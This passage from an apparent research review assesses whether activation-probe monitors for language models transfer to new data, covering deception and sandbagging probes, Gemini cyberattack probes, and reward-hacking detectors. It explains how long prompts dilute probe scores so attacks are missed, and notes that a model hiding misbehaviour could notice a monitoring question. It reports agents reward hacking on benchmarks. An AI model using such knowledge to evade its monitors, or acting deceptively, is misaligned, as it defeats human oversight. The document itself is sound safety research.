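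Still, a pool that only matches its best source can be useful, because a developer rarely knows which source is best. With detailed prompts, Llama wrote the best instruction-following data when the probe had 80 examples, but DeepSeek's data was better when it had 590. Llama's examples were also the best for the high-stakes probe and the worst for the harmful-replies probe. Checkervarty could discover this only by testing the probes on labelled target data.

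## Changing what the probe reads instead of its training data

A developer can also keep the training examples and change what the probe reads. The probe might use a different layer or token, only some of the directions in the activations, or the activations after the model is asked a question about the text. Many of these changes take far less work than generating thousands of conversations, so changing the training data is worth the effort only if it achieves something they don't. The changes differ in what a developer must know about the target data. Some need labelled target examples, and a developer who has those could train the probe on them instead.

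### Choosing the layer and the token

The simplest change is to read a different layer or token. Stacey and colleagues tested this with their answer-reliability probes, changing only the probe's input. The table shows the average PRR (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) for two models and three question-answering datasets.

| What the probe reads | Training data matches the test | Varied data without the test dataset | Data from a different task |
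|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Middle layer, random token of the answer | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Middle layer, average over prompt and answer | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

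The last layer does almost as well as the middle one on matching data, so a developer who tested only on source data would see little reason to prefer either. The same is true of the choice of tokens. A probe on the last token of the answer scored 0.57 on matching data, nearly as much as one that averaged over the whole answer. After training on a different task, it scored only 0.09, less than a probe on a random token of the answer.

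Most of these scores come from a single training run, which matters more under large shifts. On one dataset, the last-layer probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a different task, scored −0.33 in the original run but averaged −0.02 over five runs. The middle-layer probe averaged 0.29, so its advantage isn't just luck. Middle layers also did better for five of the six models Stacey and colleagues tested, while later layers worked better for Qwen2.5-3B.

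One possible reason is that the last layers mostly prepare the model's next word. In the experiment with Alice's and Bob's sums, probes on later layers often tracked the answer the model was about to give instead of the correct one.

Starting from the middle layer requires no target data, but finding the best layer may, as it did for Kumar's deception probe.

### Selecting principal components

A developer can also restrict the probe to some of the directions within a layer. Principal component analysis provides a convenient set of directions to choose from. The first component, p_1, is the direction along which the source activations vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The calculation doesn't use labels. A probe that uses only a chosen set S of components has the score

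$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i \in S} c_i\,(p_i \cdot x)$$

This is still a linear probe, but it can't use a shortcut that lies entirely in the components left out.

In practice, the components rarely separate a property from its shortcut so neatly. The source data's scores along different components are always uncorrelated, so a property and a shortcut that are correlated in that data can't each have a separate component. In the earlier two-cue example, where ρ is 0.9, the first component is about 0.42u + 0.91v and the second is about 0.91u − 0.42v. Ignoring noise, a probe that reads only the second component has a margin of 1.75 on contradicting texts, so the shortcut no longer misleads it. But its margin on agreeing texts is just 0.06, which makes it almost useless on them.

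Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on 231 role-play answers, 172 of them deceptive, and tested them on three other datasets. In the first, a model that has traded on inside information writes a report about the trade. In the second, someone asks the model to confirm that it did not use inside information. The third contains sandbagging.

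A probe on the full activations scored an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirmation dataset, where the ceiling was 0.950, so there was little room for improvement. It did worse on the other two datasets.

| Target data | Full activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with target labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
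| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars used target labels to choose from the first 100 components. They started with none. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component, fitted the probe's weights on the role-play data, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. The search stopped after choosing 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. They then measured AUROC on target examples that the search had not used.

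The result shows that role-play data can produce a good probe for the other datasets, but the search isn't a practical method because it used about 200 labelled insider-trading reports and 500 labelled sandbagging examples. Training directly on the same number of examples gave slightly higher scores.

The improvement is also weak evidence that the datasets share a representation of deception. Among 100 components, many will have role-play weights that happen to point the right way for a given target, and a search guided by target labels can pick those out. If one set of components transferred to all the targets, the three searches should have selected many of the same ones. Only five components appeared in more than one of the final selections, compared with about four expected from random selections of the same sizes. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much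 of the improvement comes from the target labels alone, but the study doesn't include this test.

Simple rankings did not reliably find the useful components. Choosing the components with the most variance worked only for the confirmation dataset. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as well as using the full activations. Yoo and Skapars also ranked components by their weights in a probe trained on the target data, then refitted the weights on role-play. This worked for the insider-trading reports but was worse than chance for sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets but in opposite directions, so the weight fitted on role-play has the wrong sign for the target data.

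The language-model method needs no target examples. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave no component more than 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that got a 6 in each of two runs. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. GPT-5-mini gave only a 3 to a component that contrasted medical leave with project updates, although the search with target labels had chosen that component for two of the datasets.

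The 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the label-guided search on the insider-trading reports, and 25% on sandbagging. They also did better than the 19 components with the most variance and than the 81 that the language model rejected. A comparison with random sets of 19 would also have been useful, because using fewer dimensions can itself help a probe trained on so few examples. The study covers one model and one source dataset, so it is unclear how often the method would work.

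A set of components that suits one target may not suit another. When Ying and colleagues erased the directions for one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds got worse by different amounts. This suggests that different pairs of datasets share different directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders approximate each activation by combining a few latents. These latents offer another set of directions, and a probe can read a handful of them instead of the full activation. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of text but no labels or target data. Many latents correspond to recognisable concepts, so researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few of them would use the intended concept and ignore incidental cues.

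The results have mostly been negative. Smith and colleagues trained their harmful-request probes on prompts with four jailbreaks and tested them on prompts with two others. They also made harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking the model only to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar test examples, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data.

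The team then trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of each activation. It performed only 0.002 worse than a probe trained on the activations themselves on test examples similar to the training data, but 0.048 worse on the new data. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered mainly on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations reduced this drop in performance only to 0.039. The comparison favoured the linear probe in one way, because the team had already used an autoencoder to find shortcuts and remove them from the data.

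Kantamneni and colleagues tested more kinds of shift. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for eight tasks and changed the test data by translating it, altering names, replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, or using harder versions of the task. Logistic regression on the full activations generally transferred better than a probe on latents.

They then checked whether bad latents caused the poor transfer on three tasks. For each task, one language model described the eight latents that differed most between the classes, and another ranked them by relevance. The second model also received a description of the shift, so the method used some information about the target data. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the paper's account of the third contradicts itself. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

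In one of these tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The latent was relevant to the task, but it represented the English phrase instead of the concept, so deleting other latents could not fix the problem.

Goodfire's report that autoencoder probes transferred better at Rakuten is an exception, but it covers only one task. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that the negative results don't vindicate linear probes either. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts' directions must overlap, so a linear probe for one concept also picks up others. Training can cancel this interference for the combinations of concepts in the source data, but not necessarily for new combinations. The paper proposes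 working out, separately for each example, which few concepts are active. This takes more computation than an autoencoder's single pass. It is harder to test whether this helps on real activations, because nobody knows the true list of concepts.

### Deleting unwanted features

SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses latents to remove a shortcut from a classifier that has already learned it. The developer finds the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy, and a person judges whether each is relevant to the task. The developer then sets the irrelevant ones to zero inside the model and may retrain the classifier on the same data. The method doesn't need target examples or examples where the shortcut fails, but the person must be able to recognise which latents are irrelevant.

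Marks and colleagues tested this method on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, was only 63% accurate on test data where gender and profession were unrelated. Deleting 55 latents and retraining the probe raised its accuracy to 93%, matching a probe trained on balanced data.

Critics later showed that this task was too easy to be a good test. They deleted gendered pronouns and titles from the training biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe, which reached 86.5% at the layer used originally and 93.7% at an earlier one. They also found that deleting just ten latents, all from the point where the words enter the model, gave most of the improvement that deleting all 55 did before retraining. SHIFT may therefore have worked here only because deleting the latents had almost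 the same effect as deleting the words.

This doesn't show that SHIFT would fail on harder problems. SHIFT can expose a shortcut that the developer hadn't noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. A more convincing test would use a shortcut that isn't tied to particular words, such as detecting whether an answer pleases the user instead of whether it is correct.

### Asking the model a question first

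A model processing a conversation doesn't necessarily compute whether the text contains violence. In prompted probing, the developer prompts it to do so by adding a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, then trains the probe on the activation at the end of the question. This requires a description of the property but no target examples.

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested the method on a version of GPT-4o, using probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few training examples. With enough examples, they also did better than the model's own "Yes" or "No" answer to the question, and the difference was largest for detecting wrong answers.

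Tillman and Mossing also tested how well probes for harassment and violence transfer from English text to other languages, and from single messages to longer conversations. They compared methods at equal performance on the source data, so a method couldn't look robust just because it was better overall. In all four cases, prompted probes transferred at least as well as ordinary ones. Probes on sparse-autoencoder latents transferred worse than ordinary ones in two.

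The main drawback is extra computation, since an ordinary probe needs no extra tokens. Suppose a conversation has T tokens, each question has q tokens and the developer monitors N properties. If the question comes both before and after the conversation, the model has to process the whole conversation again for each property, which takes roughly N(T + q) tokens. If the question comes only afterwards, the model can process the conversation once for all the properties, which takes about T + Nq tokens. With 2,000-token conversations, 40-token questions and ten properties, asking only afterwards takes 2,400 tokens instead of 20,400, and it worked almost as well.

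Tillman and Mossing point out a more serious risk. If a model had learned to hide its misbehaviour, the question could reveal the monitoring and trigger the hiding. An ordinary probe gives the model no such signal.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, reduced the computation the method needs and examined why it works. They added about 29 tokens directly after the user's message, read the probe there, and then discarded the tokens, as in the typing-error study described earlier, so the model didn't have to reread the conversation. They trained probes for malicious messages on three models, using 13 datasets and leaving out one at a time. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing, averaged over the nine datasets that contain malicious messages.

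| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| An instruction to classify the length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| An instruction to classify as A or B, with no explanation | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
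| An instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign". Naming the real property helped mainly at a strict 1% false-positive rate. These results count against the explanation that the question helps by making the model consider whether the message is harmful. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify matters more than the criterion it is given, but classifying by length made the Llama probe worse, so the format alone can't fully explain the results.

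The gains were largest where the ordinary probe was weakest. On two datasets, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from about 0.80 to 0.90. The Qwen probe improved less, partly because it was already close to perfect. The additions also helped probes that read many tokens, although the best wording varied with the model and the type of probe. A developer can use a standard instruction without target data but would need labelled examples to find the best wording. Both researchers work for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment.

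### Whether these methods can replace better data

Few studies directly compare changing what a probe reads with changing its training data. The clearest comparison is the typing-error study by David and colleagues, in which training on misspelled messages helped less than either of two changes to what the probe read. Those changes had an advantage because the errors mostly disturbed nearby activations.

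Two other results allow a rougher comparison. In Kumar's experiment with speaking styles, changing the layer the probe reads improved it much more than adding four styles to the training data. On the biographies, deleting words from the data worked about as well as deleting latents from the model.

Training data matters more when the property itself looks different in the target data. The answer-reliability probes trained on a different task did much better when they read the middle layer instead of the last, but they still scored less than half as well as middle-layer probes trained on matching data. Stacey and colleagues found similar results with two or four times as many training examples, so more mismatched data was no substitute for matching data.

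Methods that change what the probe reads can also depend on what the source data covers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read an activation's similarity to the activations of a fixed set of source examples, called anchors. When such a probe was transferred between two sets of maths problems and to a different model at once, it scored 7.4 points higher than a standard probe that stayed on one model. Transfer was less reliable for probes of harmful content, and real chatbot conversations were further from the anchors than the curated prompts were. A developer could measure that distance without labels, but the natural fix would be to add anchors that resemble the new conversations.

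The evidence therefore supports using these methods together with better data. David and Fomin had already trained their probes on a varied set of benchmarks, and adding the instruction still helped on the benchmark they left out. A developer can start by reading a middle layer, averaging over the reply and, if the extra computation is acceptable, adding a classification instruction. None of these steps requires target data. If the probe still fails, the source data probably lacks something the target data contains.

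How much each approach helps under a realistic shift is still unknown. Yoo and Skapars selected components for a probe trained only on role-play. Adding a second kind of deception to the training data might have helped more, or made the selection unnecessary. To find out, researchers would need to train probes on narrow data and on varied data, each with and without the selection, and test all four on the same new dataset.

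## What monitors at deployment scale show

A monitor for a commercial model has to handle inputs that most of the experiments so far left out, such as conversations that turn harmful only after several messages and prompts as long as several books. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed public account of building one. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

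### How the Gemini team built its test sets

Harmful requests about hacking closely resemble requests from ordinary security work, so the team needed both attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. Security experts collected the short harmless requests, such as one asking how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. The harmful ones start with harmless or ambiguous questions and escalate over several turns. The look-alikes develop similarly but never become malicious. The team made the look-alikes in the training set by joining single-turn conversations.

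The researchers built each very long harmless prompt by taking a user's coding request and having Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects. They added the code before or after the request until the prompt approached the model's limit of about a million tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They isolate the effect of length, but a real conversation might spread its harmful content over many messages instead of one short passage.

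The training data covered ordinary short requests, short attacks, short look-alikes and both kinds of multi-turn conversation. It included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones. Very long prompts and deliberately disguised attacks appeared only in the test. The ordinary requests in training came from one Google product, while those in the test were coding requests from another. The team chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts.

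### Why averaging loses a short passage

Suppose a monitor averages a probe's token scores and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. The prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that score +8 each, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt has 200 tokens, the average is 3.5. If it has 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful tokens.

An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but enough ordinary tokens will still outweigh them. If each harmful token has e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful passage gets 99.8% of the weight in the short prompt and 4% in the long one.

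The team's first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. A small neural network first converts each activation x_j into a shorter vector y_j. The probe has H learned vectors v_h, called heads, and its score is

$$f(X) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text cannot dilute the score. But a single misleading token can trigger a false alarm.

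The second remedy takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten consecutive tokens and then uses the highest one. For one head, with attention weights a_j and value scores v_j, the average for the window ending at token t is

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad f(X) = \max_t \bar v_t$$

The table applies each rule to the invented example, using one head. The last row is a harmless prompt in which one stray token has a value score of +8 but receives no extra attention.

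| Prompt | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 100 harmful | 3.5 | 8.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 900,000 tokens, 100 harmful | −1.0 | −0.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 900,000 tokens, one stray | −1.0 | −1.0 | 8 | −0.1 |

Monitors that take the maximum over token scores have a serious problem with false alarms on long prompts, because a single stray token can trigger one. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time.

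### Missed attacks and false alarms

The real results follow the same pattern. "Flagged" in this table means that the monitor raised a false alarm on a harmless prompt.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long prompts flagged | Short prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
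| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Attention, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 21.9% |
| Rolling windows (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The selected probe catches nearly all the long attacks without MultiMax's high false-alarm rate. But it still wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 7,000 false alarms per million requests.

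Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. In a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would take about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The activations for all the long prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training.

These results may understate how well a linear probe can do. On public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.81, compared with at least 0.94 for an earlier logistic regression, probably because the team had tuned its training settings for larger probes. Poor tuning could explain some of the missed multi-turn attacks, but it matters less for the long attacks, where averaging alone is enough to hide the harmful passage.

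The new pooling rules are also not fully independent of the test, even though the probes were trained on short prompts. The researchers designed the rules to address failures on long inputs and chose their probe after comparing test results. They also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search also produced MultiMax independently, and its best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, but the feedback used to guide the search included some long prompts.

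Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their results on long inputs clearly support the claim about architecture. On public datasets where the training and test data matched, a plain attention probe did as well as any other probe, so the rolling windows seem to help specifically with the shift in length.

The evidence that diverse data helps is less direct. The main comparison doesn't include a probe trained without multi-turn conversations, so it doesn't show how much those 41 attacks helped. But changing the architecture left many multi-turn attacks undetected, and training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's problem with length. None of the monitors, including the language models, held up against deliberate attempts to evade them.

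### What the weighted error hides

The weighted error combines the error rates e_i on nine test sets:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 for false alarms on security look-alikes and 5 for missed attacks. These weights reflect that almost all real requests are harmless. However, the published errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the error would be about 4.2% for the selected probe, 7.3% for plain attention and 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

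Either way, a monitor can have a low error and still perform badly. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an error of only 8.8% with the weights that match the published results, so the linear probe's 6.2% is not much better than having no monitor.

The paper's text also describes a variant of the rolling probe as better than all the language models, but in the published results the variant's error is 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

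The differences among the best probes are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. When they resampled the results, the selected probe beat plain attention more than 99.6% of the time but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The probes' error bars include variation from the choice of seed but not from the limited number of test examples, so they understate the full uncertainty.

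Choosing the best of the 100 seeds reduced the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical seed, but the median reduction was only 0.3 points. The gap between the best and worst designs was much larger. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one the team chose, which is unsurprising when the validation data contains only short prompts.

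### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade clears any request that the probe scores below a threshold t₀, flags any scored above a higher threshold t₁, and leaves the cases in between to a language model.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model deciding every case. They then reassign cases to the probe from the top and bottom of its range of scores, each time choosing those that add the least error per language-model call saved. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right about a case that the language model gets wrong.

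A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, the cascade sent either 8% or about 3% of requests to Flash; different parts of the paper give different figures.

The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers compared the thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade. A cascade also misses any attack that the probe confidently clears. If the first stage were a mean-pooled probe, most long attacks might never reach the language model.

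### Monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by cheating, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes meant to detect this in AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools.

Goodfire found a direction associated with reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples, though the intended targets are much more complicated. On three common agent benchmarks, it found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

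Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the agents' written reasoning. Success on several probed models would show that the method transfers, but a developer would still have to fit a probe for each model because their activation spaces are separate.

To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers built to do well on speed tests instead of being fast in general. Another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These examples suggest that the direction captures something broader than a coding style. They also suggest that a monitor could raise false alarms when a model is only reading about cheating.

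Whether a flagged run is a false alarm depends on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do without cheating. If 96% of runs count as hacking, only 4% are left for measuring false alarms, so a developer would need many more honest runs to estimate a low false-alarm rate.

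*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* found that, in simulated household and shopping tasks, a high reward-hacking score did not necessarily mean that the agent was about to exploit the scoring rule. A developer might accept such false alarms when looking for faulty training tasks, but not when deciding whether to stop a customer's agent.

A probe also has to improve on simpler checks. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic with a planted bug in the reward checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did string matching and other checks on the output. The model learned only obvious tricks, so the result doesn't show that output checks would catch subtler ones.

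Monitors that read text can also do well on more realistic tasks. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models. The best prompted monitors detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.96.

Goodfire proposes using its probes to pause training runs in which a model cheats and to find tasks that encourage cheating, but says work on these interventions is ongoing. It has since used probe signals as part of the reward during training. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this method has been tried only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Booth also reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential problems before an answer reaches the user.

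### When an update changes the probed model

Even if users keep sending the same kinds of request, a developer may change the model that processes them. The probe then reads activations from a model it was not trained on.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes and tested them after common updates to the models. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small correction to its weights, or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

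Quantization rarely hurt the probes. In 840 tests, 1.9% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, and none ended below 0.70. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% lost that much and 14% ended below 0.70. QLoRA was slightly worse, with 54% of probes losing at least 0.05.

The effect also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some updates trained the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the directions that the personal-information probes used. But training the models to refuse unsafe requests had little effect on the probes that distinguished those requests from similar safe ones.

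*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that fine-tuning a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 8 to 10 points, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

The updated models usually still contained the information. When Duan retrained probes on the new activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair takes less work because it needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix A that makes the new activations resemble the old ones, and applies the old probe to A·x instead of the new activation x.

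By Duan's criteria, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criteria required recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but the average recovery was much higher. The privacy probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Updating the probed model can also make the old threshold wrong with little change in AUROC, as the new writing style did in the made-up example near the beginning. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the probed model with a publicly released update. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would not have detected a problem in any of the tests.

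Raising every score by the same amount could cause a change that large. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and flags 15%.

The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the other nine, it at least doubled in only two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both the type of update and the format of the prompts, so it isn't clear which mattered.

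Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. Realigning the activations alone was not enough. With one standard way of fitting the realignment matrix, the rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. A developer who realigns a probe should also reset its threshold, using prompts that still resemble the monitor's real traffic.

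### Numerical differences between runs

The probed model's activations can also change slightly even when its weights and the prompt stay the same. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. In a format that keeps eight significant binary digits, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each result is rounded back to 256, but adding the two ones first and then adding 256 gives 258. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together.

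In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes that classified film reviews and spam on three language models, varying the batch size and number format. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their decisions differed between runs, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points.

The decisions differed more often when the probes read the model's reply. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of them differed. The rounding sometimes changed which word the model chose, and the two runs then produced different text. The decision changed in 12.9% of cases where the recorded tokens differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

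These changes barely affected accuracy, which moved by only 0.3 points on average at the twentieth token because about as many decisions changed in one direction as in the other. But for a developer investigating why a monitor flagged a reply, it matters whether a second run gives the same result. Saving the original reply and running that text through the model again would avoid most of the problem.

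The tests used batches of at most 16 and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a large commercial service might behave differently. Safety monitors also often classify harder cases than these, and more of their scores may lie close to the threshold.

### What private data leaves unresolved

The Gemini study used company data, including user requests and attacks collected by experts, so outsiders cannot check the labels or run their own probes on the same prompts. Kramár and colleagues themselves suspect some labels are wrong.

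Access matters because the published figures for the long attacks are inconsistent. The team started with 2,147 long attacks and found that 1,711 were built from requests in the short training data. Removing these left 436, but the table of sample counts lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set. The published miss rates fit neither number, but nearly all of them match a set of 231, in which the selected probe would have missed seven attacks. With so few examples, its true miss rate on such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%.

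The results also come from prepared test sets, and most of the multi-turn and long attacks are synthetic, so the results don't show what share of real users' attacks the deployed probes catch. Even Google would find that share hard to measure, because it would have to find the attacks its monitors missed.

Outside researchers could still test the main finding on an open-weight model. The method for lengthening prompts requires only short requests and public code, so they could compare averaging, MultiMax and rolling windows on data anyone can inspect.
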